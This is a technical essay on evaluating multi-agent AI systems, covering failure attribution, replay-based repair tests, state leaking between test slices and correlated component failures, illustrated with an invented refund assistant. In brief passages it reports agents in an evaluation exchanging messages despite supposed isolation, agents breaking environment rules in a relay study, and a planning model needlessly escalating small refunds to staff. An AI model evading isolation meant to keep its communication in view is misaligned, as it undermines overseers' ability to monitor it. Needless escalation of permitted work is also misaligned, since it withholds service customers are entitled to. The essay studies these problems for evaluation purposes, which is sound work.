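The evaluator first describes the system as a set of states, one per component. Each state has a model that computes an output, a routing function that selects the next component, and a scoring function that compares two outputs. The evaluator runs the system on the original input and records a trace of which components ran, with their inputs and outputs. The evaluator then runs the system on the altered input, and the software aligns the two traces by matching each component with its counterpart.

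Component i scores S_i = 1 if its two outputs pass every comparison and 0 if they fail any. For an object detector, for example, the altered image must not produce new objects, and the boxes around the remaining objects must overlap closely with the original ones. The pair of runs counts as a system failure if any component scores 0. The share of component i is then

FC_i = (failed pairs in which component i deviates) / (all failed pairs),

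α_i = FC_i / Σ_j FC_j.

The algorithm also adds to a component's count if it ran in only one of the two traces.

These shares can mislead when one component's error changes the next component's input. Suppose the retriever deviates in 60 of 100 failed pairs, the planning model deviates in 90, and nothing else deviates. The planning model's share is 90/150, or 60%. But both deviate in 50 of the pairs, and in those the planning model may only have applied the wrong clause the retriever gave it. A deviation also counts as a failure even if a later component corrects it and the customer gets the right result.

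Chowdhury and D'Souza tested the method on a railway camera system, a group of image classifiers and software that reads text in photographs. None of them used a language model to plan or act. The railway system has an object detector and five classifiers, but only two of the classifiers ran during the tests. The reported α scores for four of the image distortions were:

| Component | Impulse noise | Glass blur | Fog | Brightness |
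|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Speed-sign classifier | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Main-signal classifier | 0.013 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

Under the formula, each column should add up to 1, but these columns don't, so the figures cannot be the shares it defines. Rescaling them gives the detector 68% of the blame under impulse noise and 42% under glass blur, so the choice of distortions affects the result. For the refund assistant, spelling mistakes might mostly disturb the retriever while rewording might mostly disturb the planning model, and the evaluator would have to decide how much of each to include.

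The classifier experiment compared SETA's estimate of each model's accuracy with its actual accuracy. The estimates were within 2 points, but they ranked the wrong model as the weakest. SETA ranked a custom network last at 81.33%, behind VGG16 at 81.74%, but VGG16 was actually less accurate, at 79.84% compared with 80.00%. The text-reading results compare images rather than components, so they do not test whether SETA can find the component behind a failure.

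Chowdhury and D'Souza did not compare SETA with any other attribution method, and their experiments had no known faulty component to find, unlike the tests with injected faults in the ordering agent. They call SETA a proof of concept and acknowledge that its scores show correlation, not causation. Their runs were deterministic, but an agent's planning model can give different answers to the same message. An evaluator applying SETA to agents would therefore first have to measure, as a control, how often components deviate when nothing has changed.

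### Asking a language model to assign blame

A simpler method is to give a language model the record of a failed run and ask what went wrong. To test this, Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark, which has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

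GPT-4o then judged the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. Averaged over both types of system in the benchmark, with and without access to the correct answer, the results were:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
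| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The method that was best at finding the agent was worse than chance at finding the step, and even the best method for finding the step was only slightly better than chance. Reading the whole log got within five steps of the labelled error in 43.1% of the longer logs, which came from a system called Magentic-One. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in those logs. A judge could therefore still help a developer decide which component to examine first.

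However, some of the labels are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labels name the coordinating agent as the cause in 4 of these runs and another agent, usually the web-browsing one, in the other 21.

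Judges can make the same mistake when the log leaves out what happened between components. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 failures, 56 of which the reference labels attributed to the path between the model and its tools. A judge that read each log in a single pass blamed the language model for 97 of the 102. An evaluator should therefore record what each component received as well as what the previous one sent.

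Newer methods report much higher scores, but mostly on other tasks. *ASCon* (2026) reports average accuracies of 81.6% for identifying the faulty agent and 63.9% for the faulty step on its main test set, and uses Who&When only as a separate test on unfamiliar data. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports 28% to 31% step accuracy on the AgentErrata dataset, where a single judge scored 2% to 4%. These figures don't show that step accuracy on the same problem has risen from 14% to 64%.

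Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failed runs with more reliable labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the cases that then failed. The location of each inserted error is therefore known, but natural failures may be harder to diagnose.

High scores can also come from patterns in the labels. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time on the failures they studied. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the rule was hardly better than chance. Anyone testing a judge should compare it with simple rules such as "always the last step" on the same logs.

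### Repairing one step and running the rest again

To find out whether a step caused a failure, an evaluator can change it and rerun everything after it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated online shop with refunds, product recalls and damage reports. Their software restores the state just before step t, replaces the agent's action a_t with a corrected action a′, and lets the same agent continue without help. It does this k times, and then k more times with the original action. The effect of the repair is

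ρ(t, a′) = (successes with a′) / k − (successes with a_t) / k.

The comparison with the original action is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second attempt even if its action isn't changed. When Canale and Soulis picked random steps and repeated the original action, 27.7% of continuations succeeded, even though they had selected failures that the agents rarely recovered from. *MASIF* (2026) found that, in a set of maths problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed without any repair.

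A single successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked. *VERSE* (2026) counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds, but if 42% of failures recover spontaneously, about 18% of useless repairs would still pass. *DoVer* (2025) reports that editing a step and resuming recovered 49% of failures on GSMPlus, a source of *MASIF*'s maths problems. The setups may differ, but much of that recovery could have happened without the edits.

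One case from *ReplayRCA* shows how much the choice of repair matters. An agent issued refunds for late deliveries and then sent the customer an email that failed the final check. Nine of the 13 models that Canale and Soulis tested chose to replace the email. With the new email, four or five of the five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original. Two other models had the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, and three continuations succeeded, compared with none with the original step. Another model changed the amount of the last refund, and all five continuations failed, although three had succeeded with the original amount.

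Even five continuations on each side of the comparison are too few to detect moderate effects. If three of the ten succeed, all three would fall on the same side by chance one time in six.

Over 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). After correction for multiple comparisons, the differences between models could all be due to chance, and 5 of the failures were not repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra was the most likely to choose the same step as the other models but ranked only eighth at repairing failures, so the judge that agrees most with the others may not be the best at repair.

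For the chair, an evaluator might find one success in 20 continuations with nothing changed, two in 20 with the retriever's output corrected, and 19 in 20 with the planning model's proposal corrected. Changing the checking model's approval to a rejection would also stop the refund but would not show that the checking model was at fault. A replacement output has to be what the component's contract requires for the input it received.

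### What the evaluator has to save

Ordinary trials can start from a clean state, but this test needs the exact state partway through a run. For the refund assistant, that includes the order database, the customer memory, the policy documents and the date. The evaluator also has to save the model versions and settings, and the messages and tool results each component has received. Login sessions, retry counters and the position of any random number generator must be saved too, and are easier to forget.

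Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, showed that a replay can differ from the original run if it restores the random seed but not the random number generator's position. They took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored each one with the same seed. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states. At a 20% failure rate, they differed in 20. Five copies of each snapshot always matched one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. Saving the generator's position made every restored run match the original.

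Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Under the recorded settings, 42 runs matched the original output, database changes and test result. Resetting the random generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were in the printed text about expired login tokens, and the final databases usually agreed. Discarding every mismatched run would still have skewed the sample toward runs with few logins, because without the resets, all 41 runs with at most one login matched, compared with 1 of the 30 with more.

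Exact replay is often impossible when the language model runs on a provider's servers. The evaluator can instead run many continuations from the restored state, with and without the edit, and compare their success rates. This requires first checking that the unedited continuations succeed about as often as the original system does from that point.

### Faults inside components and between them

Developers also need to know what kind of fault they are repairing. Cemri and colleagues (2025) created a widely used taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, called MAST, with 14 failure modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of each category; the refund examples are invented:

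| Category | Share | Example in the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | The planning model ignores an instruction to ask for a photograph |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | The planning model leaves the reason for a refund out of its proposal |
| Task verification | 21.3% | The checking model approves a refund without checking the amount |

MAST's categories do not separate faults inside one agent from faults between agents. MAST classifies disobeying the task's requirements as a specification issue, even if the requirements were clear and one agent ignored them. It also classifies a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action as misalignment between agents, though only one agent is involved.

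Component contracts help distinguish component, coordination and specification faults. If a component breaks its contract despite receiving the right input, the fault is in that component. If one component sends the necessary information but the next never receives it, the fault is in coordination. If every component meets its contract and the customer still gets the wrong result, the fault is in the specification. The chair case has a specification fault as well as the planning model's mistake, because nobody gave the checking model access to the customer's message, which it needed to detect that the report of damage was false.

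MAST labels describe symptoms, so a developer cannot tell from them what to repair. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that each common failure mode had between 4 and 11 kinds of origin. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Cemri and colleagues often saw verification failures in successful runs too.

### When two faults combine

A failure is harder to trace to one component when it depends on two faults. For example, if the planning model proposes a wrong refund and the checking model approves it, correcting either error would prevent the payment.

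Suppose a customer wants to change the address on an order that has already shipped. The order-database tool returns an old record that lists the order as waiting, and the planning model ignores the shipping status. To handle the request correctly, the model must both receive the right status and use it, so repairing only one component does not fix the failure. Tests that repair one component at a time would therefore not identify either as a cause.

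The evaluator can find such cases by replaying all four combinations. With invented success rates:

| Faults | Neither repaired | First repaired | Second repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposal, wrong approval | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Old record, unread status | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages what a repair adds when it comes first and when it comes second. If v is the success rate after a set of repairs, the credit for repairing A is

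½ [(v(A) − v(none)) + (v(A and B) − v(B))].

In both rows, each repair gets 45 points of credit, but either repair alone would have prevented the wrong refund, while the address change needed both. Dividing the blame into shares hides this difference from the developer, so it is more useful to list the smallest sets of repairs that would have prevented each failure. For the wrong refund, the shop can then choose whichever repair is cheaper or helps more of its other slices.

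## Testing whether shared state links the slices

A customer might change the delivery address on an order and then, two weeks later, ask for a refund because the item arrived broken. Tests that run each slice from a fresh start can show that the assistant handles each request well, but not whether the first request affects how it handles the second.

Telephone companies had the same difficulty after computer-controlled switches made optional services possible in the 1960s. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a feature interaction as a case where one feature modifies or influences another in defining how the whole system behaves. Suppose Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has blocked all calls from Alice. The forwarding service replaces the caller's number with Bob's, so when Alice calls Bob, the call appears to come from Bob and reaches Carol. Both services work as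 intended, but forwarding overwrites the number that blocking reads. *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, a survey of research from 1988 to 1998, describes such interactions as a major obstacle to introducing new services.

### Channels between slices

The evaluator can start by listing every channel through which one conversation could affect another. Each channel can carry links that exist in the live shop and links that exist only in the tests. With invented examples:

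| Channel | Link in the live shop | Link only in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Customer memory | Notes from the customer's earlier cases | Notes from an earlier trial with the same test customer |
| Conversation context | A customer asks for an address change and a refund in one chat | Messages from the last trial that the harness did not clear |
| Database records | An address change and a refund on the same order | A refund entry from an earlier trial |
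| Files | A photograph the customer sent for an earlier claim | A folder of expected results that the assistant can open |
| Caches | An order record that the database tool keeps for five minutes | A stored reply to an identical test message |
| Budgets | A daily limit on refunds without staff approval | One spending cap on model calls for all trials |
| Rate limits | A limit on payment requests per minute, reached on a busy day | The same limit, reached because 50 trials run at once |

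The tests have to reproduce the links in the middle column and remove those in the last column. The evaluator can decide which column a link belongs in by asking whether the same thing could happen to a real customer.

Customer memory and conversation context connect only requests from the same customer, so a test of those channels has to use one customer for both slices or it will miss any link that exists. Budgets and rate limits also connect requests from different customers, so a customer's refund may depend on how many other people asked for one that day.

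### Removing links the harness creates

Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment, because leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. If ten trials fail because the test machine ran out of memory, the evaluator learns very little about the assistant.

Computing resources can also change scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and fewest resources. Trials that run at the same time on one machine share its resources, so an evaluator who runs 50 at once may get a different score from one who runs five.

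A practitioner's post, *how to do agentic evals*, recommends making a disposable copy of a template for every run and giving overlapping runs their own copies of the services they use. Microsoft (2026) warns that user names, folder names and file paths in the test environment can influence an agent. For example, a test customer called "late_return_07" would give the refund assistant a strong hint.

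The evaluator also has to check that the isolation works. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluation organisation METR, found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

State that leaks between tests can make slices look linked when they aren't. When Zhang and colleagues tested the food-ordering agent, leftover orders made results worse on the same test sets whichever layer the team broke, which looked just like a real dependency. The team had to clear those orders from the tests.

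They discovered the mistake by running the whole suite twice without breaking anything. Some results changed, although nothing in the agent had.

The shop's evaluator can run the same check before testing any pair of slices. Because the refund assistant's results vary, the evaluator needs enough trials in both passes to compare success rates.

### When a fresh start gives the wrong answer

An evaluator can also remove too much. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a relay in which one agent worked on a computing task for up to 7 steps and a second agent then took over for up to 8. The second agent did not see the first one's conversation but inherited its workspace, including any files the first agent had changed. "Harm" meant that the agent carried out an action that broke one of the test environment's rules.

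Zhao and colleagues measured how often the second agent caused harm from three starting points, using the same tasks and random seeds:

| Second agent starts from | Runs with harm | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The workspace in a live relay | 184 of 1,600 | 0.115 |
| A clean workspace | 285 of 1,600 | 0.178 |
| A saved copy of the first agent's final workspace | 188 to 190 of 1,600 | 0.118 to 0.119 |

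The last row is a range because two of the saved copies failed and their outcomes are unknown.

The clean start overstated the harm rate by 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.8), more than the 3-point margin that Zhao and colleagues had set before the experiment for treating two rates as equivalent. The saved workspace met that standard, with a difference of less than half a point.

The clean workspace lacked the first agent's changes, which the second agent would normally read. With the inherited files, the second agent may have had fewer chances to cause harm because the first had already done some of the risky work. In another system, inherited files could just as easily lead the second agent to cause more harm, so an evaluator can't assume that a clean start is the cautious choice.

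The experiment used two copies of the same agent in one kind of environment, so the 6-point error may not carry over to other systems. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the restored files matched the originals in all 1,599 runs that started from a saved copy. However, they checked only files, and the refund assistant also keeps state in its database and customer memory.

Testing from saved states is compatible with Anthropic's advice to use a clean environment. A clean environment can contain six months of customer notes, as long as the evaluator chose them and every trial starts from its own copy. For the shop, the evaluator could run the address-change slice many times, save the database and memory after each run, and start refund trials from copies of those saved states.

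Saved states also go out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that retains state becomes a different test subject from week to week, even if nobody has announced a change to the system. If the evaluator saved the states in March, when most customers had one or two notes, the refund trials may no longer represent the shop in September, when regular customers have ten.

### A table of reads and writes

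Testing every slice after every other slice soon requires thousands of trials. Order matters because an address change might affect a later refund even if a refund doesn't affect a later address change, so twelve slices have 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs. At 100 trials per pair, that is 13,200 trials.

Software testers can skip many test sequences. In *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014) recorded which shared variables and files each test in a program's test suite read and wrote. They then ran short sequences of tests, skipping any in which no test read something an earlier test had written.

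For slices, let W(A) be everything slice A writes and R(B) everything slice B reads. The evaluator marks the ordered pair "A then B" for testing if

W(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅,

meaning that the two sets have at least one item in common. For the refund assistant, the main entries would be:

| Slice | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible refund | Order record, refund entries, customer notes | Refund entry, customer note |
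| Ineligible refund | Order record, refund entries, customer notes | Customer note |
| Address change | Order record, customer notes | Address in the order record, customer note |
| Order status | Order record, customer notes | Customer note |

These four slices form 12 ordered pairs, and the rule marks all of them because every slice reads and writes customer notes. Without the notes, the rule would mark only four pairs: an address change before each of the other three slices, and an eligible refund before an ineligible one.

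The shop could reduce the work by saving fewer notes. Customers probably don't need a permanent record of having asked where a parcel is. If order status conversations left no notes, the three pairs that start with an order status conversation would not need testing. In a catalogue of twelve slices where only four leave notes and no other channel matters, 4 × 11 = 44 pairs remain, which reduces the 13,200 trials to 4,400.

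The count of 132 leaves out cases where a slice follows itself. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues found one test that gave a different result when it ran twice, because it changed a database that it also read. The refund assistant could have a similar problem if a customer returns two lamps in the same week, so the evaluator should also test each slice that reads what it writes by running it twice in a row.

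Filling in the table is harder for an agent than for ordinary software, because the planning model may look up different things on each run. If it opens a customer's older orders in one run out of 50, there is a 67% chance that none of 20 trajectories will show it. The evaluator should therefore combine the reads and writes from many trajectories and add any others that the slice's tools allow.

Some reads also change shared state. Looking up an order uses part of a rate limit and may put the record in a cache. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues cautiously handled a similar problem by treating every read of a changeable shared variable as both a read and a write.

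### Running a marked pair

For each marked pair, the evaluator compares several conditions:

1. Run each slice alone from a fresh start.
2. Run the first slice, keep the state it leaves, and run the second.
3. Do the same in the opposite order.
4. Run both slices at the same time.
5. Compare each slice's success rate in steps 2 to 4 with its rate in step 1.

The evaluator can reuse a slice's fresh-start results for every pair that includes that slice. The two slices in a pair have to involve the same customer if the channel is notes, or the same order if it is an address. The evaluator should include some runs in which the first slice fails, because a failed address change may leave different state from a successful one.

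Running two slices at once can reveal faults that don't appear when they run one after the other, in either order. Zave gives the example of a service that keeps trying to connect two people until both their phones are free. Alice and Bob each activate it to reach the other. Either request would have worked on its own, but when their phones become free, the two attempts start at about the same time and both fail, and the service retries both after the same short delay.

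The shop could have this problem too. Suppose a customer opens two chats and asks for a refund for the same lamp in both. In each chat, the system finds no earlier refund and the checking model approves the request, so the shop pays twice. The order-database tool's contract covers a single approved command that arrives twice, so it doesn't cover these two separately approved commands.

The double payment happens only if both conversations look for earlier refunds before either one records a refund. Two conversations with six steps each can overlap in

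C(12, 6) = 924

different orders, so starting them together and waiting for the wrong overlap could take a long time. A better method is for the harness to pause one conversation just after it reads the refund entries, run the other to the end, and then resume the first.

For simultaneous runs, the evaluator also has to mark pairs that write the same item, even if neither reads it. For example, two conversations might both replace a customer's delivery instructions, and the one that finishes last would erase the other's change.

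### Links missing from the table

The table covers only known channels. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues missed one dependent test because their software did not track variables in code the program loaded while running. An evaluator could just as easily overlook a cache inside the payment service.

Running the slices in random orders can show whether shared state links them. Suppose the evaluator runs 200 random sequences, each with all twelve slices once and the same test customer throughout. For any two slices A and B, A comes before B in about 100 sequences and after B in the rest, so the evaluator can compare B's success rate in the two groups. The same 2,400 trials cover all 132 ordered pairs.

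Even if no slices were linked, 132 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce six or seven false alarms on average, so the evaluator should retest each suspicious pair directly against a fresh start. The direct test also makes the cause easier to find, because only one slice runs before the slice being tested, compared with an average of five or six in a random sequence.

Zhang, Jalali and colleagues provide evidence for both methods. They collected 96 order-dependent tests from the bug trackers of open-source projects. At least 82% showed their order dependence when developers ran only one or two tests, and only two of the 96 were known to require running three. These results support starting with pairs, but the 82% figure may be too optimistic because developers are more likely to notice and explain a problem involving two tests than one involving ten.

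They then ran the human-written test suites of four programs in 1,000 random orders each and found 29 dependent tests, including every one that their other methods found. Four of these tests failed only after a particular sequence of three tests. For the largest suite, with 3,875 tests, the random orders took about an hour and a half. They estimated that trying every pair would take 46 days, or about 6 days with the table of reads and writes.

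A single run in reverse order found 21 of the 29, so it is a sensible first check, although 18 of the 21 were in one program. These experiments excluded tests whose results vary between runs, but agents' results normally do vary, so a single failure in a new order would prove little about the refund assistant.

Shared state can also hide a fault. Two tests for an Apache programming library revealed a bug by failing when developers ran them alone. They passed in the usual order because earlier tests had set a value that the library should have set itself. The developers resolved the bug three years after the first report. In the shop, answering an order status question might load a record into a cache and hide a fault in how the system retrieves that record for refunds.

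Hidden links also make some common time-saving methods unreliable. *When tests collide* (Lam, Zhang and Ernst, 2015) notes that reordering tests, running only some of them and running them in parallel all assume that the tests are independent. If a team reruns only the slices that failed last time, it may leave out the earlier conversation that caused the failure and conclude that the problem has gone away.

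Pairs and short sequences won't reveal links that build up slowly. If the shop allows $5,000 of refunds a day without staff approval, a test with two $40 refunds won't reach the limit. The evaluator can instead start the trial with only $30 of that allowance left. Similarly, a refund trial could start with 50 customer notes to test whether the planning model still picks out the relevant one.

### Refunds after an address change

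Suppose the evaluator has 200 cases in which the customer is eligible for a refund, and randomly chooses half of them to follow an address change. In those 100 cases, the customer changes the address before the order ships, receives the item and later asks for a refund. The other 100 cases have no earlier conversation. Refunds succeed in 95 of the cases with no earlier conversation and 80 of the cases that follow an address change.

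The difference is 15 points. Its standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.046,

so the 95% confidence interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 4.6, or about 6 to 24 points. The address change very probably lowers the success rate, but the size of the drop is uncertain. With 20 trials in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about −5 to 35, and the evaluator could not rule out chance.

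The address change left two things behind, a new address in the order record and a note in customer memory. To find out which one matters, the evaluator restores them separately and runs 100 new trials for each combination:

| State kept from the address change | Successful refunds |
|---|---|
| Address and note | 80 of 100 |
| Address only | 94 of 100 |
| Note only | 79 of 100 |
| Neither | 95 of 100 |

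The note accounts for nearly all of the drop. In the failed trajectories, the planning model often treats the recent change of address as a sign of an account takeover and passes a $40 refund to staff. These trials fail because the shop wants staff to handle only refunds above $500.

The planning model's explanation may not be the real reason for its decision, so the evaluator can also replace the note with an irrelevant one of the same length, such as a note about the customer's preferred delivery time. If the success rate returns to about 95%, the content of the original note caused the problem. If it stays near 80%, the planning model may do worse with any note at all.

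A pair that shows no difference in the test may still have a real one. If refunds succeeded in 95 of 100 trials in both groups, the 95% interval for the difference would extend 6 points either way. To use the 3-point margin and 90% interval from the relay experiment, the evaluator would need about 290 trials in each group, even if the two observed rates were identical. It makes sense to run that many trials for pairs where a small drop would matter and accept a wider margin for the rest.

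### Interference without a failure

The address change itself worked. The database had the right address, and the customer received a correct confirmation. An evaluator who looked only for failures that spread from one slice to another could miss this case.

Engineers who design car electronics have had a similar discussion. Their safety standard, ISO 26262, requires "freedom from interference" between some elements, which means that no failure of one element causes another to fail in a way that could violate a safety requirement. Haworth (2017) quoted the standard's definitions in *A question about ISO26262*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, and wondered whether this wording was exactly what was intended.

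Read literally, the standard's definition does not cover an element that disrupts another while still doing its own job. Drew (2017) replies that anyone who would leave such an element unfixed because it hasn't technically failed has more serious problems than the standard's wording. Slice separability avoids this difficulty because it is defined by comparing results on the second slice, whether or not the first one failed.

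Freedom from interference also leaves out failures with a shared cause, because it concerns only failures that one element causes in another, according to exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*. The standard's broader term is "independence", which Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes as the absence of any dependent failure that could violate a safety requirement. When the planning model and the checking model both misread the clause on opened headphones, neither has interfered with the other. Evaluators need to estimate separately how such shared weaknesses affect the whole system's reliability.

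### Isolating the state or testing the combination

Once the evaluator has found the cause, the shop can either remove the link or keep it and test the two requests together. Removing it makes sense when customers gain nothing from it. The order record already contains the new address, so the assistant has little reason to save a note about it. The shop could stop saving these notes, or give the planning model only notes about the current order, excluding address changes.

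The evaluator then has to rerun the tests for refunds that follow an address change and for any other slice that used the notes. Order status replies, for example, might have relied on the notes to explain why a parcel was going to a different town. If those replies get worse, the shop has moved the problem from one slice to another.

Some links are useful. Zave emphasises that feature interactions can be good, and that whether one is good or bad often depends on what people want. One of her examples is a personal phone directory that lets Bob see his friend Alice's name instead of her number when she calls. In the shop, a note that the customer has already sent a photograph of the broken lamp saves them from sending it again. Resetting customer memory for every conversation would remove that benefit.

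The shop might decide that staff should review any refund requested soon after an address change, since a thief who takes over an account could do both. The correct outcome in all 100 trials would then be to hand the request to staff, and the 80 refunds that the evaluator counted as successes would be failures. The shop has to decide this before the evaluator can score the combination.

If the link stays, the combination should become a slice of its own. Its starting state is a delivered order with a changed address and the note from that conversation, and its success condition follows from the shop's decision. The evaluator also needs to know how common it is. Suppose the shop keeps its current refund rule and one in ten eligible refunds follows an address change. The success rate across all eligible refunds is then

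0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%,

compared with the 95% that fresh trials alone would suggest. Eligible refunds make up 24% of requests, so the new slice takes 2.4% and leaves 21.6% for the original one.

The average differs by only 1.5 points, but refunds would fail four times as often for customers who have recently moved. Most marked pairs will probably show no such effect and so won't need a combined slice. But the shop should permanently keep the test of two simultaneous refund requests for the same lamp, even if customers rarely make them, because a later change to the database tool could bring the double payment back.

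## Estimating system reliability when components fail together

When failures of the whole system are rare, counting them directly takes thousands of trials, so an evaluator may instead estimate the system's failure rate from the measured failure rates of its components. The usual method is to multiply the component rates, which is correct only if the components fail independently.

### The product rule

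For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

This always holds. If the events are independent, P(B | A) = P(B), and the formula becomes P(A) × P(B). For m independent components that succeed with probabilities p_1 to p_m,

P(all succeed) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m.

Ten components that each succeed 99% of the time would all succeed together 90.4% of the time.

Engineers distinguish series designs, in which every part must succeed, from redundant designs, in which one success is enough. The refund assistant's planning model and checking model are a series design for eligible refunds, because the customer gets the money only if the planning model proposes the refund and the checking model approves it. For ineligible requests, they are a redundant design, because the shop loses money only if both make a mistake. When components fail together, the product rule underestimates the reliability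 of series designs and overestimates that of redundant ones.

### A condition that affects both parts

Components often fail together because some requests are harder than others for all of them. Suppose the failure rates of two parts depend on a condition c, such as whether the relevant policy clause is ambiguous. Let a(c) and b(c) be their failure rates under that condition. Even if the parts fail independently once the condition is fixed,

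P(both fail) = E[a(c) b(c)] = E[a(c)] E[b(c)] + Cov(a(c), b(c)),

where E is the average over conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. The covariance is positive when the two failure rates rise and fall together. The condition may be shared state, such as an outdated order record that both models read, or a property of the request that nothing in the system can change.

Suppose the clause is ambiguous in 10% of requests. Each part fails 2% of the time when the clause is clear and 50% of the time when it is ambiguous, so its average failure rate is

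0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%.

The covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.02)², or about 2.07 percentage points, and it adds the same amount to the chance that both fail and the chance that both succeed:

| Outcome | If the parts were independent | With the ambiguous clause |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.46% | 2.54% |
| Exactly one fails | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| Both succeed | 86.9% | 88.9% |

A series design is slightly more reliable than the product rule predicts, but a redundant design fails more than five times as often as predicted. Adding 2.07 points to its predicted failure rate of 0.46% brings it to 2.53%.

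An evaluator who knows about the condition can still apply the product rule separately to requests with a clear clause and requests with an ambiguous one. Both parts fail on 0.04% of the clear requests and 25% of the ambiguous ones, so the shop could send the ambiguous ones to staff. Evaluators can't do this for every condition that matters, because nobody knows them all.

Covariance can also be negative. Suppose one checking model is weak on dates and another on amounts, and half the requests test each skill. If each checker fails on 18% of the requests in its weak area and 2% of the others, its average failure rate is 10%. If their failures are independent within each type of request, both fail on only 0.36% of requests, compared with 1% if their failures were independent overall. A second checker is therefore most useful if it does well on the requests the first one often gets wrong.

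### Bounds that need no assumption

The Fréchet bounds give the full range of possible results when the evaluator knows only each part's own success rate:

max(0, p_1 + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p_1, …, p_m).

A series design does worst when no two parts fail on the same run. If four parts each succeed on 95% of runs, at most 4 × 5% = 20% of runs fail, so at least 80% succeed. The product rule gives 81.5%. If the four parts each succeed on only 75% of runs, every run could fail, although the product rule gives 32%.

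For a series of very reliable parts, an evaluator can add up the failure rates without assuming independence, and the total will be only slightly higher than the estimate under independence. Redundant designs have no such shortcut. In the worst case, their parts' failures overlap completely, and the chance that all parts fail equals the lowest of their failure rates. For example, two checkers that each fail on 6.8% of requests might fail on the same requests, in which case the second checker would add nothing.

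### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

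*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) compared 27 versions of a program, written independently from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable on its own, according to *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990). But more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, reports that each version went through a million tests. He quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that they had to reject the independence model at the 99% confidence level for the particular problem they had set.

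Redundancy came from hardware, where parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that its success there does not automatically carry over to software, whose faults are in the design. An input that is hard for one programmer is often hard for others too, which creates the positive covariance described above.

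Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. We can't estimate from one programming problem how often separately written programs fail together in general, but the experiment is enough to show that developing programs separately does not guarantee that they fail independently.

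Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the assumption that software versions fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that two versions fail together less than once in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs without a joint failure. Those runs would bound the pair's joint failure rate directly, so the testers would no longer need to assume independence.

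### Language models that make the same mistakes

N-version programming was expensive because a company had to pay for every version. Language models have made versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the idea again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Asking several models the same question and taking the majority answer relies on the same assumption as N-version programming, that failures are independent.

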